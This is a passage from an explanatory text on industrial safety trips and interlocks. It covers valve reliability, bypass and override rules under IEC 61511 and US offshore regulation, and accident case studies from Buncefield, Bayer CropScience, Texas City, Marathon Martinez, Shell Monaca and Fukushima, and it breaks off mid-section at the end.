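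With these rates, the vessel's trip would have a PFD of 0.04 to 0.05, even before counting the logic solver, making it a SIL 1 function instead of SIL 2. The vessel would rupture about once in 19,000 to 26,000 years instead of the intended 100,000. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because some of the 279 failures were valves that closed slowly but might still have been fast enough for a mild upset, and at least 30 came from two design mistakes that affected many valves at once. But those mistakes did happen, and the manufacturer's failure rate for a single valve would not have included them.

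A thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *SIL Follow-Up in the Operational Phase of Safety Instrumented System* (2011), compares four published methods for checking a safety system's reliability in operation against the prediction. In three of them, the company responds to a poor result by changing the test interval, since redesigning a running plant is seldom reasonable. For the vessel, that would mean a full test, and perhaps a shutdown, every two to three months, and a better valve or a second one might well be cheaper.

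The true rates across the industry may be higher still. Every installation in the survey could spare its engineers for several days and had maintenance records good enough to review, and badly run sites are less likely to meet either condition.

### Buncefield, December 2005

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had a trip that should have stopped a storage tank from overflowing. *Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators who investigated, describes how the trip failed when it was needed.

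Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres of petrol. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms as the tank filled. A separate high-level switch, set above those alarms, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

A delivery began at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none of them sounded. The supervisors habitually relied on the alarms and did not notice. They also had no direct reading of the flow from the pipeline supplying the tank, so they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

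The high-level switch did not respond when the petrol reached it, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. At 06:01, after more than 250,000 litres had escaped, somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

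This fault developed more slowly than the vessel's. The supervisors had two and a half hours to act between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing, but they had no indication in the control room that they needed to.

Nobody meant to disable the switch on Tank 912. It had a test lever, which a technician raised to simulate a full tank and then returned to horizontal. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch stopped working. That lower position existed only so that customers could use the same model to detect low levels, and it had no purpose on this tank. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it.

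The switch could therefore pass its test and stop working as soon as the technician left. The standard PFD formula assumes that a device works just after a successful test. At Buncefield the test could disable the device, so testing more often would not have helped. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told other depots to lock the lever back in place after each test. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, which is better because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to lock it.

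The gauge was also far less reliable than any sensible analysis would have assumed. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. For an ordinary controller, HSE accepts claims of no better than one dangerous failure in about eleven years. Not every failure would have led to an overflow, since supervisors sometimes noticed that the gauge had stuck and freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. But these fixes made the fault look minor, and neither the depot nor Motherwell, which also maintained the gauge, established why it kept sticking.

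The two safeguards shared no parts, but the same weak management looked after both. In April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept the tank in use until Motherwell fitted the new one in July. A neighbouring tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. The control room screen showed an emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and several supervisors did not know this. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies, with combined fines and costs of almost £10 million.

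The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that a few simple process-safety indicators would have alerted managers to the underlying problems. Counting trips alone would not have been enough, because a switch that never acts produces none. Managers could have learned more by tracking how often the gauge stuck, how often the level passed its highest alarm, and whether someone other than the installer had confirmed that the switch was back in service after a test.

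Such indicators depend on people writing things down. The depot had an electronic defect log, but the gauge's 14 failures were not in it, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed. If a survey of equipment reliability had used that log, the gauge would have appeared to be working well.

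## Bypasses and overrides

The level switch at Buncefield stopped working by accident. Companies also turn trips off deliberately, usually for sound reasons, and the plant lacks their protection until someone turns them back on.

Some plants could not start without bypasses. Suppose the vessel has a second trip that closes the feed valve when the pressure is below 5 bar, because a sudden loss of pressure may mean that a pipe has broken. Before start-up the vessel is empty, so this trip keeps the feed valve closed and prevents the pressure from rising. Somebody has to override the trip until the pressure reaches 5 bar.

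Technicians also need bypasses for tests and repairs, and operators use them to avoid a spurious trip when an instrument is faulty.

### Ways to switch off a trip

A start-up override should disable only the function that is in the way. On the vessel, the low-pressure trip is off while the high-pressure trip stays active. Engineers can program the override to end once the pressure passes 5 bar, or after a fixed time, so that nobody has to remember to remove it. Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* says that staff at Total's Port Arthur refinery in Texas must remove the override as soon as the readings are stable. The refinery does not require a risk assessment form for it, on the grounds that the trip has already acted and that start-up procedures call for extra checks. The first reason is weak, because the purpose of the override is to let the feed flow again.

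A maintenance bypass disconnects a whole instrument from the trip logic. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2025), the American offshore regulator, explains in a safety alert that the logic solver then ignores the instrument's signal at any value, even if the transmitter loses power. If one transmitter serves both the low-pressure and high-pressure trips on the vessel, an operator who uses a maintenance bypass to get past the low-pressure trip also disables the high-pressure trip, just as the vessel starts to fill.

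A group bypass disables several devices with one selector. This is convenient when technicians are working on a whole section of the plant, but it can easily include devices they didn't need to disable.

Engineers can also force a signal by typing a value into the workstation they use to program the logic solver. The logic solver then uses that value regardless of the instrument's reading. The consultancy Kenexis gives the example of a level transmitter forced to 50 percent, which would show a half-full tank while the tank overflowed. Engineers can force an output too, so that a shutdown valve stays open even when the trip logic would close it.

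Bypassing an output usually removes more protection than bypassing an input. If the vessel's shutdown valve also closes when gas detectors find a leak, bypassing its output disables this gas trip along with both pressure trips. Bypassing the pressure transmitter leaves the gas trip working. Kenexis therefore designs most of its systems to let operators bypass inputs but not outputs.

Redundancy reduces the protection lost during a bypass if engineers have planned for it. Suppose the vessel has three channels with two-out-of-three voting, and technicians take one out of service. If the logic counts the missing channel as a vote against tripping, the other two must both signal a trip, and the PFD rises to 0.017. If the logic lets either remaining channel trip the plant, the PFD is 0.0005, but there are more spurious trips until the third channel returns to service.

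### What the rules require

IEC 61511 and 30 CFR 250.869, the American regulation for offshore platforms, both allow bypasses under certain conditions. The table summarises the main requirements of IEC 61511 alongside those in eCFR's *§ 250.869 General platform operations*.

| | IEC 61511 | 30 CFR 250.869 |
|---|---|---|
| When a plant may keep running | If a hazard analysis finds that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough | During start-up, maintenance or testing, with the minimum number of devices out of service |
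| Authorisation | Key locks or passwords, backed by management controls | The regulator's approval before bypassing emergency systems for start-up |
| Time limit | The company must set one | "Temporarily", with no number of hours |
| Compensation | Measures that keep the process safe during the bypass | People must monitor the function until the device is back in service |
| Display | Operators must be able to see that a bypass is active | A flag and a visual indicator for each device |
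| Records | A log of bypasses | None in this section |

The IEC's rule on forced signals is stricter than its rule on bypass switches. Engineers may not force signals to make the process run, for instance to push a batch on to its next step. They may force signals for maintenance if they follow a written procedure and access is secure, and they must announce each forced signal or have it set off an alarm. Kenexis recommends the alarm because it leaves a record that an auditor can compare with the authorisations.

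A compensating measure often replaces an instrument with a person. Kenexis advises companies to record which measurement that person watches, what value prompts them to act, what they then do, and whether they have enough time to do it. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes another clause, under which compensating measures have operating limits, including a maximum duration.

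Kenexis takes the maximum duration of a bypass from the reliability calculation. In that calculation, engineers commonly assume that a repair takes up to 72 hours, a figure chosen so that a device that fails on Friday evening can wait for Monday's day shift. At the Port Arthur refinery, each bypass may last 60 hours, or five shifts, with risk controls in place. A shift supervisor or superintendent must authorise any extension beyond that, and when the extension runs out, the refinery must provide equivalent protection.

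The offshore regulation relies more on people watching the process. On a platform with a computer-based safety system, they must sit at a control station that shows the relevant conditions and the active bypasses, and they must be able to override a bypass and shut in production from there. The regulation also protects emergency systems, such as manual shutdown and fire and gas detection, more strictly than ordinary trips. A company that bypasses part of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance must provide equivalent protection.

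### What 88 hours cost the vessel

Bypass time adds to a trip's PFD almost hour for hour. Let *f* be the fraction of the year for which the trip is off. Its PFD during that time is 1, so:

total PFD = f + (1 − f) × PFD in service

The vessel's trip has a PFD of 0.0088 in service. If the company bypasses it for 1 percent of the year, about 88 hours, and does nothing to compensate, its average PFD for the year is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0088, or about 0.019. The trip falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1 and misses its target of 0.01.

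| Hours bypassed per year | Total PFD | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0088 | 1 in 114,000 years |
| 11 | 0.0100 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 60 | 0.0155 | 1 in 64,000 years |
| 88 | 0.0187 | 1 in 53,000 years |
| 192 | 0.0305 | 1 in 33,000 years |

The company can therefore afford about 11 hours a year. A single uncompensated bypass of 60 hours would exceed that by a wide margin.

The yearly average also doesn't show how much the risk rises during the bypass. With the trip off, only the relief valve can prevent a rupture after the controller fails, and ruptures become about 114 times as likely. In 88 hours at that level, the vessel runs as much risk as the company tolerates in a year.

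The formula assumes that the controller is no more likely to fail during a bypass than at any other time. That is optimistic, since people use bypasses during start-ups and repairs, when upsets are more common. If controller failures were ten times as frequent during those 88 hours, the vessel would rupture about once in 9,200 years.

Compensating measures can restore most of the protection lost during a bypass. If somebody watching a separate gauge closed the feed by hand nine times out of ten, the total PFD would be 0.0097, just inside the target. But the vessel's worst fault raises the pressure from 15 to 19 bar in 20 seconds, which is too fast for a person to be that reliable. The company could slow the fault by restricting the feed line to a tenth of its usual capacity during the bypass. That would stretch the 20 seconds to more than three minutes, perhaps long enough for someone who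 stands at the valve with nothing else to do. The vessel would produce much less, though, and the company might prefer to shut it down.

Some consultants would allow far more time. In *Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service*, Bridges and Massello (2025) propose letting a layer with a nominal PFD of 0.01 be out of service for up to eight days a year, even with no alternative device available. They reason that the figures in a layer of protection analysis are only order-of-magnitude estimates, so a change matters when it is large enough to round the PFD up to the next power of ten, which happens at about 0.032 on their scale.

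Rounding the vessel's probability of failure on demand does not remove the extra risk, although Bridges and Massello are right that nobody knows the figure to two significant figures. A bypass of eight days (192 hours) would make the vessel rupture three times as often as its owner can tolerate. Bridges and Massello forbid bypassing two layers that protect against the same accident at the same time, but one of their optional rules lets a company bypass both in the same year. If the trip and the relief valve were each out of service for eight days, at different times, the rupture frequency for that year would be about five times the target. Their limits suit a plant whose protection is well above its requirement, but this vessel has almost no margin.

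### What inspectors found on five platforms

BSEE inspected five production platforms off the US Gulf coast in 2025, each run by a different company. Its alert of 9 June describes several ways companies failed to follow their own written bypass rules.

Several companies required staff to tag and track bypassed devices, but staff were not recording them adequately on paper or electronically. On several platforms the data historian, the software that stores alarms and operator actions, was not working. Company procedures also called for audits of bypass practice, but BSEE received none for these platforms.

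Operators commonly used a maintenance bypass for every purpose, because it worked for start-up, testing and repair alike and prevented nuisance trips. At start-up, this could disable high-pressure protection along with the low-pressure trip. BSEE found that some start-ups did not require disabling the high-pressure protection, so the practice broke the rule to bypass as few devices as possible. Some platforms had group selectors but no list of which devices to bypass for each routine job, and the main safeguard against bypassing too many was the control room operator's competence.

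Operators left devices on sumps and emergency shutdown devices at boat landings in bypass for long periods because waves and bad weather set off their alarms and trips. One company allowed bypasses of up to 12 hours after only a conversation between the control room operator and the platform's manager. Companies also disagreed about whether "maintenance" included troubleshooting, which matters because an instrument under troubleshooting may be reading correctly.

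In the worst case, a project team had changed the trip program to bypass groups of devices during construction, while the platform was shut down. Nobody reversed the changes before production resumed, and the platform ran with its entire safety system bypassed without the staff knowing. A rule on how long operators may use a bypass switch would not have caught this, because no operator had used one. BSEE recommends documenting every such program change and confirming its reversal before the project ends.

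The alert is evidence of how bypass rules fail, but it can't show how often they do. It covers only five platforms, and inspectors who choose sites by risk are likely to find more problems than they would at an average site.

Researchers could answer the second question with logs from many installations. *Inhibits and Overrides* (2011), a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, examined operator logs from a group of installations run by the oil company Statoil. It looked for inhibits that stayed on for a long time, redundant signals that operators had inhibited together, periods of unusually heavy use, and instruments that appeared repeatedly.

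If operators keep bypassing the same instrument, engineers should ask what is wrong with it. A bypass left on for months suggests that nobody is responsible for removing it. If two redundant signals are inhibited at the same time, a function may be lost completely, even though each bypass looked harmless to the person who approved it. A company can't check for any of these patterns if its data historian is off.

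### Bayer CropScience, August 2008

At a Bayer pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, operators bypassed an interlock that had hindered their work for years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) shows how the habit developed and contributed to two deaths.

The plant made methomyl, which Bayer used to produce an insecticide called Larvin. Some methomyl ended up in waste solvent, which the plant burned as boiler fuel. The methomyl first had to be destroyed in a 17,000-litre pressure vessel called the residue treater. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, so operators were supposed to part-fill the treater with clean solvent and heat it to 135°C before adding any waste. At that temperature the incoming methomyl broke down quickly, but in a cold treater it could build up and then react all at once.

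One interlock kept the feed valve closed until the treater was hot enough, and another until the liquid was circulating. These interlocks were especially important because the original designers had concluded that no relief system could protect the treater if the methomyl concentration went above the design limit.

Designers first specified a minimum of 85°C for the temperature interlock, but methomyl did not break down well enough at that temperature, so engineers raised the minimum and added a heater. More than one operator told investigators that the heater reached only about 130°C. Some operators therefore bypassed the interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees below the minimum, opened the feed valve by hand, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat.

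Before the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience, bypassing a safety interlock required a password that the control room operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-up so that operators could bypass it anyway. This had worked in earlier runs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) quotes the board's investigations manager as saying that it happened "with managers' knowledge".

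The team that carried out a hazard study in 2005 missed the practice. They assumed that operators followed the written procedure and that the interlocks stayed on. They recorded that the unit had no separate safety instrumented system and that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program, but they did not recommend improving access control.

In August 2008 Bayer restarted the unit after installing a new control system and a new treater. Management had set no specific deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running low and demand for Larvin had risen. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that pressure to resume production led the company to start before it had finished checking the equipment. The operators worked from an unapproved draft of the procedure. Many had been working 60 to 70 hours a week, but investigators could not determine whether fatigue affected their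 decisions.

A missing valve and a broken one upset the solvent mixture upstream, so methomyl that should have crystallized stayed dissolved and passed into the waste. Operators opened the centrifuge meant to collect the crystals, found none, and concluded that the reactor had not made any methomyl. Laboratory samples showed up to eight times the permitted concentration, but the staff running the start-up did not review the results. The dissolved methomyl also kept raising the liquid level in the centrifuge until the centrifuge tripped. Operators bypassed that trip too, and lost another sign of what was wrong.

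At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the treater, which was nearly empty and unheated. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The night crew did not mention the feed at the 6 a.m. shift change. When the circulation pump started that evening, the contents were at 60 to 65°C, at least 70 degrees below the minimum.

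The temperature then began to climb. The control room operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the methomyl and another waste chemical. At 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old treater, and asked two colleagues to look. The treater exploded at 10:33. One of the two men died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Eight other people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. Debris hit the steel shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

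The operators were used to a shortfall of 5 to 10 degrees, but the bypass removed the minimum temperature altogether. Bayer could have fitted a stronger heater, or asked engineers whether 125°C was safe and lowered the setting if it was. Either change would have let the operators start the unit and still kept waste out of a cold treater. With the interlock active, the feed valve would not have opened that morning, and anyone looking for the reason would probably have found the closed steam valve.

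### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Bayer's operators disabled a limit before it could act, whereas operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, held back a protection system that had already started. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, so emergency pumps came on automatically. But the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates coolant pressure. The operators had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, so they throttled the pumps. The level was misleading because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The core overheated and about half of it melted.

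A stricter password would not have stopped the operators, because they had authority over the pumps and believed they were preventing damage. A light in the control room showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. Regulators later told operators to keep the emergency pumps running until the coolant was a set margin below its boiling point. Operators can still override the automatic system under that rule, but they must base the decision on a measurement that reflects the danger better than the water level did.

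In April 1986, staff at Chernobyl disabled protections for a planned test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps. They disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked several automatic trips, including the one that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. The reactor was also in an unstable condition at low power, and it exploded soon after the test began.

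The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group at first blamed the Chernobyl accident mainly on the operators' violations. In its revised 1992 report, INSAG-7, the group gave more weight to the design of the reactor, whose control rods could briefly increase the power as they entered the core. It also accepted that the operating rules had permitted some of the bypasses. The accident is therefore weaker evidence against bypasses than people often assume, because leaving every trip active might not have prevented the explosion.

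### Poor discipline or poor design

One common explanation for misused bypasses is poor discipline, where people take shortcuts, managers tolerate them, and nobody checks. The remedies are passwords, approvals, time limits, logs and audits, and most of BSEE's recommendations are of this kind. Another explanation is that a trip or interlock doesn't suit the work, so people have to defeat it to do their jobs. In that case, the remedy is to change the equipment.

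Surveys of machine guards support the second explanation. In 2006 HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers, estimated from a survey that workers had defeated about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. Guards often get in the way when workers set up a machine or clear a jam. The percentage does not apply to process plants, because a guard can interrupt someone many times a day, while the vessel's trip should act about once in ten years. It is more relevant to frequent interruptions, such as nuisance alarms on a boat landing or the approval prompts that some users of AI agents switch off.

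Bayer's design problem did much to cause its discipline problem. The company already had the password that a stricter regime would have required, but supervisors left it available because the heater could not satisfy the interlock. If they had guarded the password and changed nothing else, operators could not have started the treater in the usual way, and somebody would soon have had to fix the heater or find another way around the interlock.

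The accident led to both kinds of change. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked Bayer to commission an independent study of the site's control rooms, covering the screens, training and fatigue. According to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the plant reported making all the improvements the study recommended, and the board closed the matter in 2013. Bayer never rebuilt the methomyl unit.

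Better design would not have prevented every case, though. On the offshore platform with the altered program, the bypasses had a proper purpose during construction, but somebody forgot to remove them. Only a record of each change and a check before restart would have caught the mistake.

Procedures also take up staff time. Bridges and Massello describe a site with about 1,000 staff and ten production plants where risk assessments for changes, including bypasses, overwhelmed the people qualified to do them. When approval takes longer than the job, staff will be tempted to skip the approval. A company can reduce this work by designing narrow bypasses for routine tasks. For example, a start-up override that affects only the low-pressure trip and ends at 5 bar needs one careful review when engineers install it, instead of a form every time operators use it.

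Repeated bypasses of the same device are good evidence of a design problem, and managers should fix the design before they tighten the rules. When a bypass is rare, the greater danger is that it covers too much or stays on too long, and the usual controls work well against that.

### Why operators still need to override

Removing all bypasses could make a plant less safe, because a trip can be wrong. Its transmitter may have failed, or its designers may not have foreseen the situation. Shutting down is also not always the safe choice. Even at Three Mile Island, operators would eventually have had to reduce the flow from the emergency pumps, which were not meant to run at full flow indefinitely.

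Port Arthur's procedure tries to separate justified overrides from dangerous ones. Staff may bypass a trip because of a faulty instrument only after other signs have confirmed the fault, even if that instrument has often failed before. They may also bypass a trip during a developing upset if they know the cause, have a well-practised way to correct it quickly, and have authorisation under a recognised procedure. Deshpande reports that they must never bypass a trip if they don't know the cause of the upset.

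This is a sensible rule, but it depends on people recognising when they don't know the cause. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they understood the rising water level, and the operator at Bayer thought the heater was warming the treater. Requiring a second, independent measurement before anyone overrides a trip makes the rule much stronger. At Bayer, the laboratory results could have provided that measurement if somebody had looked at them.

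Overrides that stop the process need far less control than those that keep it running. An unnecessary shutdown loses some production, but keeping the process running by mistake may destroy the vessel. So it makes sense to let anyone in the control room trip the plant at once, but to require a second person's agreement to prevent a trip.

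## Accidents the trip settings did not cover

Some serious accidents happened because the protection never covered what went wrong, rather than because someone bypassed a trip. The vessel's trip at 18.6 bar does not protect it if corrosion has thinned the steel until it can hold only 17 bar, and closing the feed valve does not stop the pressure rising if a fire outside is heating the gas.

Engineers may have set no limit for an unusual state of the plant, or left a dangerous variable without an automatic trip. They may have set a limit without specifying what to do when the plant passes it. Or the trip may work but leave the plant in a state that does not stay safe.

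### A plant state without an engineered limit

Shell's plant at Monaca, Pennsylvania, makes ethylene by heating ethane in seven furnaces. The furnaces produce a flammable mixture called cracked gas, which goes to a quench tower to be cooled. On the way, solid carbon collects in large pipes called coke traps. In April 2025 Shell decided to clean all seven traps for the first time since the plant opened in 2022, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). To isolate a furnace for cleaning, staff closed two motor-operated valves in series on the line to the tower.

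*Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes an explosion on 4 June. Staff were returning Furnace 5 to service with its pilot flames lit, while four other furnaces were producing cracked gas. A process control engineer who had never done the task before sent an open command to the wrong valve. The intended valve opened as well, and with both open, gas flowed backwards from the tower into the furnace. The gas reached the pilot flames and exploded six minutes after the wrong command.

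By then, more than 600 pounds (about 270 kilograms) of gas had built up in the furnace, according to *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell's ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026). The explosion burst a furnace wall, and 15 employees had to leave the area, but nobody was hurt. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) released its final report in September 2026, and *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (CSB, 2026) gives the estimated damage as $95 million.

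The control screen made it easy to move the wrong valve. It showed three valves on one logic diagram, with tags that differed only in the last digit, and it had no confirmation step. Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), an unsigned article, adds that when the engineer entered the mode for moving valves, the screen jumped back to the top, near the wrong valve. An alarm sounded as that valve began to move, but its text was almost the same as that of the alarm the operators expected, so they acknowledged it and did nothing more.

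The same article reports that the engineer had to override the safety system to move the valves, so Monaca is partly a bypass case. But the override did not bypass a backflow trip, because Shell had none for a furnace in this state. Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace technology to Shell, had provided engineered protection that worked through a local control panel, but Shell had not set up the panel for use when staff reopened the two valves.

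Shell's hazard analysis had identified backflow as a possible cause of a fatal explosion, and the company relied on 11 administrative controls to prevent it. These controls all depended on staff knowing and following Shell's rules, so one poorly prepared job could cause many of them to fail together. If the controls had been independent and each had failed one time in ten, all 11 would have failed together only once in 100 billion attempts.

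According to Bureaucracy Times, Shell had isolated furnaces and returned them to service 19 times without an accident. That record was weak evidence that the procedure was safe. If it caused an explosion once in every seven attempts on average, there would be about a 5 percent chance of completing 19 attempts without one.

The CSB recommended that Shell install an engineered control that prevents backflow in every mode of furnace operation. It also recommended that Shell search the unit's hazard analysis for other deviations that only administrative controls address, and provide an inherently safer design or an engineered control for any that could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

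The second recommendation could be expensive. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell's analysts had earlier rejected engineered controls because they thought the cost was out of proportion to the benefit. But the protection missing at Monaca was simple. Shell has since added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if the furnace-side valve is open by mistake. This interlock depends only on the positions of the two valves, so no one has to calculate a setpoint.

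### A dangerous variable without an automatic trip

On 23 March 2005, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower about 52 metres tall. They pumped liquid hydrocarbons into it for about three hours that morning while the outlet valve stayed closed. The tower had high-level alarms but no trip to stop the feed.

The level transmitter covered only about the bottom 2.7 metres. It measured the buoyancy of a partly submerged cylinder, so the reading could not rise once liquid had covered the cylinder. The reading then fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. According to the CSB's 2007 report, the display showed about 2.4 metres shortly before the accident, when the real level was about 48 metres. A separate high-level switch should have sounded a second alarm, but it failed.

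The liquid overflowed into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight opened the relief valves. The valves discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air rather than to a flare. The drum overflowed too, the vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

A high-level trip with its own transmitter could have stopped the feed hours earlier. However, operators routinely filled the tower above the level in the written procedure, because they feared that a low level during start-up would damage the furnace that heated the liquid. A trip set just above the written level would have stopped almost every start-up, and operators might well have bypassed it before long. BP needed either a trip point that allowed for how operators actually started the tower, or a start-up procedure they could follow at a lower level.

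A similar gap contributed to the deaths of two brothers 17 years later at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where they both worked. During an emergency on 20 September 2022, more than 10 tonnes of liquid naphtha escaped from a pressurised vessel and caught fire. Insurance Journal (2024) gives the loss as about $597 million. The naphtha had first overflowed from a tower upstream. The refinery relied on alarms, relief valves and trips further downstream, according to Safety+Health's *Fatal chemical release prompts safety board's call for 'preventive safeguards'*. The CSB concluded that an interlock closing the tower's feed valve when the liquid level was high would have stopped the overflow.

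### A limit without a prescribed response

Operators at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, had alarms, working instruments and a remote shutdown button, but no set temperature at which they had to press it. CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) describes how they kept trying to correct a fault for about an hour until a tube burst.

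The plant's fired heater used gas burners to heat diesel and hydrogen flowing through metal tubes. The flow also kept the tubes from overheating, so a trip was supposed to shut off the burners if the flow fell too low. The heater was starting up for the first time since Marathon had converted the plant from petroleum. On the evening of 18 November 2023, staff closed one valve on the start-up piping but did not know a second valve there was open. Most of the diesel flowed backwards through the open valve and bypassed the heater.

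The trip's flow meter was upstream of the point where the diesel branched off, so it correctly measured plenty of flow even though little of it was reaching the tubes. *Control*, a chapter of the accident handbook *What Went Wrong?*, has a simpler example. A low-pressure alarm was meant to detect the loss of a firefighting water supply. When somebody isolated the supply by mistake, trapped water kept the pressure up and the alarm did not sound.

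Two of the heater's four lit burners also had covers over their air intakes. Unburnt fuel probably rose and ignited higher up, among tubes that already had too little flow to cool them.

| Tube metal temperature | Significance |
|---|---|
| 421°C (790°F) | Alarm for the upper tubes |
| 593°C (1,100°F) | Alarm for the lower tubes |
| 604°C (1,120°F) | Design limit for all the tubes |
| 932°C (1,710°F) | Highest reading before the rupture |

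The first alarms sounded at about 11:30 p.m. Operators responded by increasing the diesel flow, which should have cooled the tubes, but the extra diesel also bypassed the heater. By 12:20 a.m., 9 of the 13 temperature indicators were in alarm. Control room staff asked a field operator to turn off individual burners by hand, which he could do only by standing next to the heater. A tube ruptured at 12:21, just after he turned off the second burner. He suffered third-degree burns to more than 80 percent of his body, and the damage came to about $350 million.

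Under Marathon's standards, operators were to find and correct the fault when a reading reached a "Normal Operating Limit", but had to stop looking and take a prescribed action, such as shutting the heater down, when it reached a "Not-to-Exceed" limit. The tube metal temperatures had only a Normal Operating Limit. Staff told the CSB that they had carried on because no Not-to-Exceed alarm had gone off. The heater did have a Not-to-Exceed limit for the temperature of the fluid leaving the tubes, but the fluid never reached it.

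An instruction to shut down at the design limit would probably have been enough here, even without an automatic trip. Some tubes had passed 593°C by 11:45, which left roughly half an hour to press a button, compared with 8 seconds in the worst case for the vessel's operator.

Marathon had an earlier warning about the flow meter. In 2018 a heater at its Detroit refinery overheated when open valves diverted the flow downstream of the meter. The company told its refineries to look for similar piping, and the Martinez staff surveyed 41 heaters. They found bypasses on 14, but the heater that later burst was not among these because its start-up piping was not meant to carry anything around the heater. In 2022 a hazard study team considered what would happen if one of the start-up valves was open by mistake, but they assumed that hydrogen would flow towards the heater and recorded no hazard.

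Another interlock should have shut the heater down when the meter on the start-up piping showed no flow. Somebody had disabled it, probably because no flow was expected there at that stage. The fault was mainly in the interlock's design, since it would have stopped the heater whenever that piping was not in use and so could hardly have been left on.

The CSB recommended that Marathon set tube temperature alarms and prescribe how to respond to them, including when to stop troubleshooting and move people away. It also asked the American Petroleum Institute to require protection, such as valve position indicators and interlocks, where piping branches off between a flow meter and a heater.

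Marathon first lowered the temperature limit for fluid leaving the tubes from 593°C to 454°C. On the night of the accident, that alarm would have sounded less than two minutes before the rupture, which may have been too late because the plant allows operators up to five minutes to respond. Marathon has also removed the second start-up valve, which makes the same diversion much less likely. According to a later CSB status summary, it now continuously monitors oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane inside the heater, which should reveal poor combustion.

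### A safe state that did not stay safe

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The control rods went in as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems.

Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the ground around the three reactors, which was 10 metres above sea level. It flooded generators and switchboards, and at Units 1 and 2 it also knocked out the battery supply. An hour after shutdown, Unit 1's fuel was still giving off about 14 megawatts of heat, around 1 percent of the reactor's full power and enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. Without lasting cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted over the next few days.

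Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. A broken pipe in that system could release radioactive steam, so designers had made its isolation valves close if the leak-detection logic lost power. When the batteries failed, the logic signaled the valves to close even though there was no leak, and the condenser largely stopped working while the reactor still needed cooling.

A more reliable trip would have made no difference. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had designed its defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its trial calculations produced a wave of more than 15 metres, but the company treated them as provisional and had not strengthened the defences by 2011. A safe operating envelope includes assumptions about the plant's surroundings as well as its process, and no instrument in the reactor could have tested the assumed tsunami height before the wave arrived.

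Shutdown states can also fail without a natural disaster. In February 2015, a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol, was in a standby mode called "Safe Park" at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. A closed slide valve was supposed to help keep hydrocarbons away from the side of the unit that contained air, but it did not hold them back and they ignited, as Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery* recounts. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year. A unit that may stay in standby for days needs measurements and limits specific to that state.

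### Where 34 control failures began

HSE looked for the origins of such gaps in 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share of incidents whose primary cause lay in each stage of the system's life. The percentages correspond to these counts:

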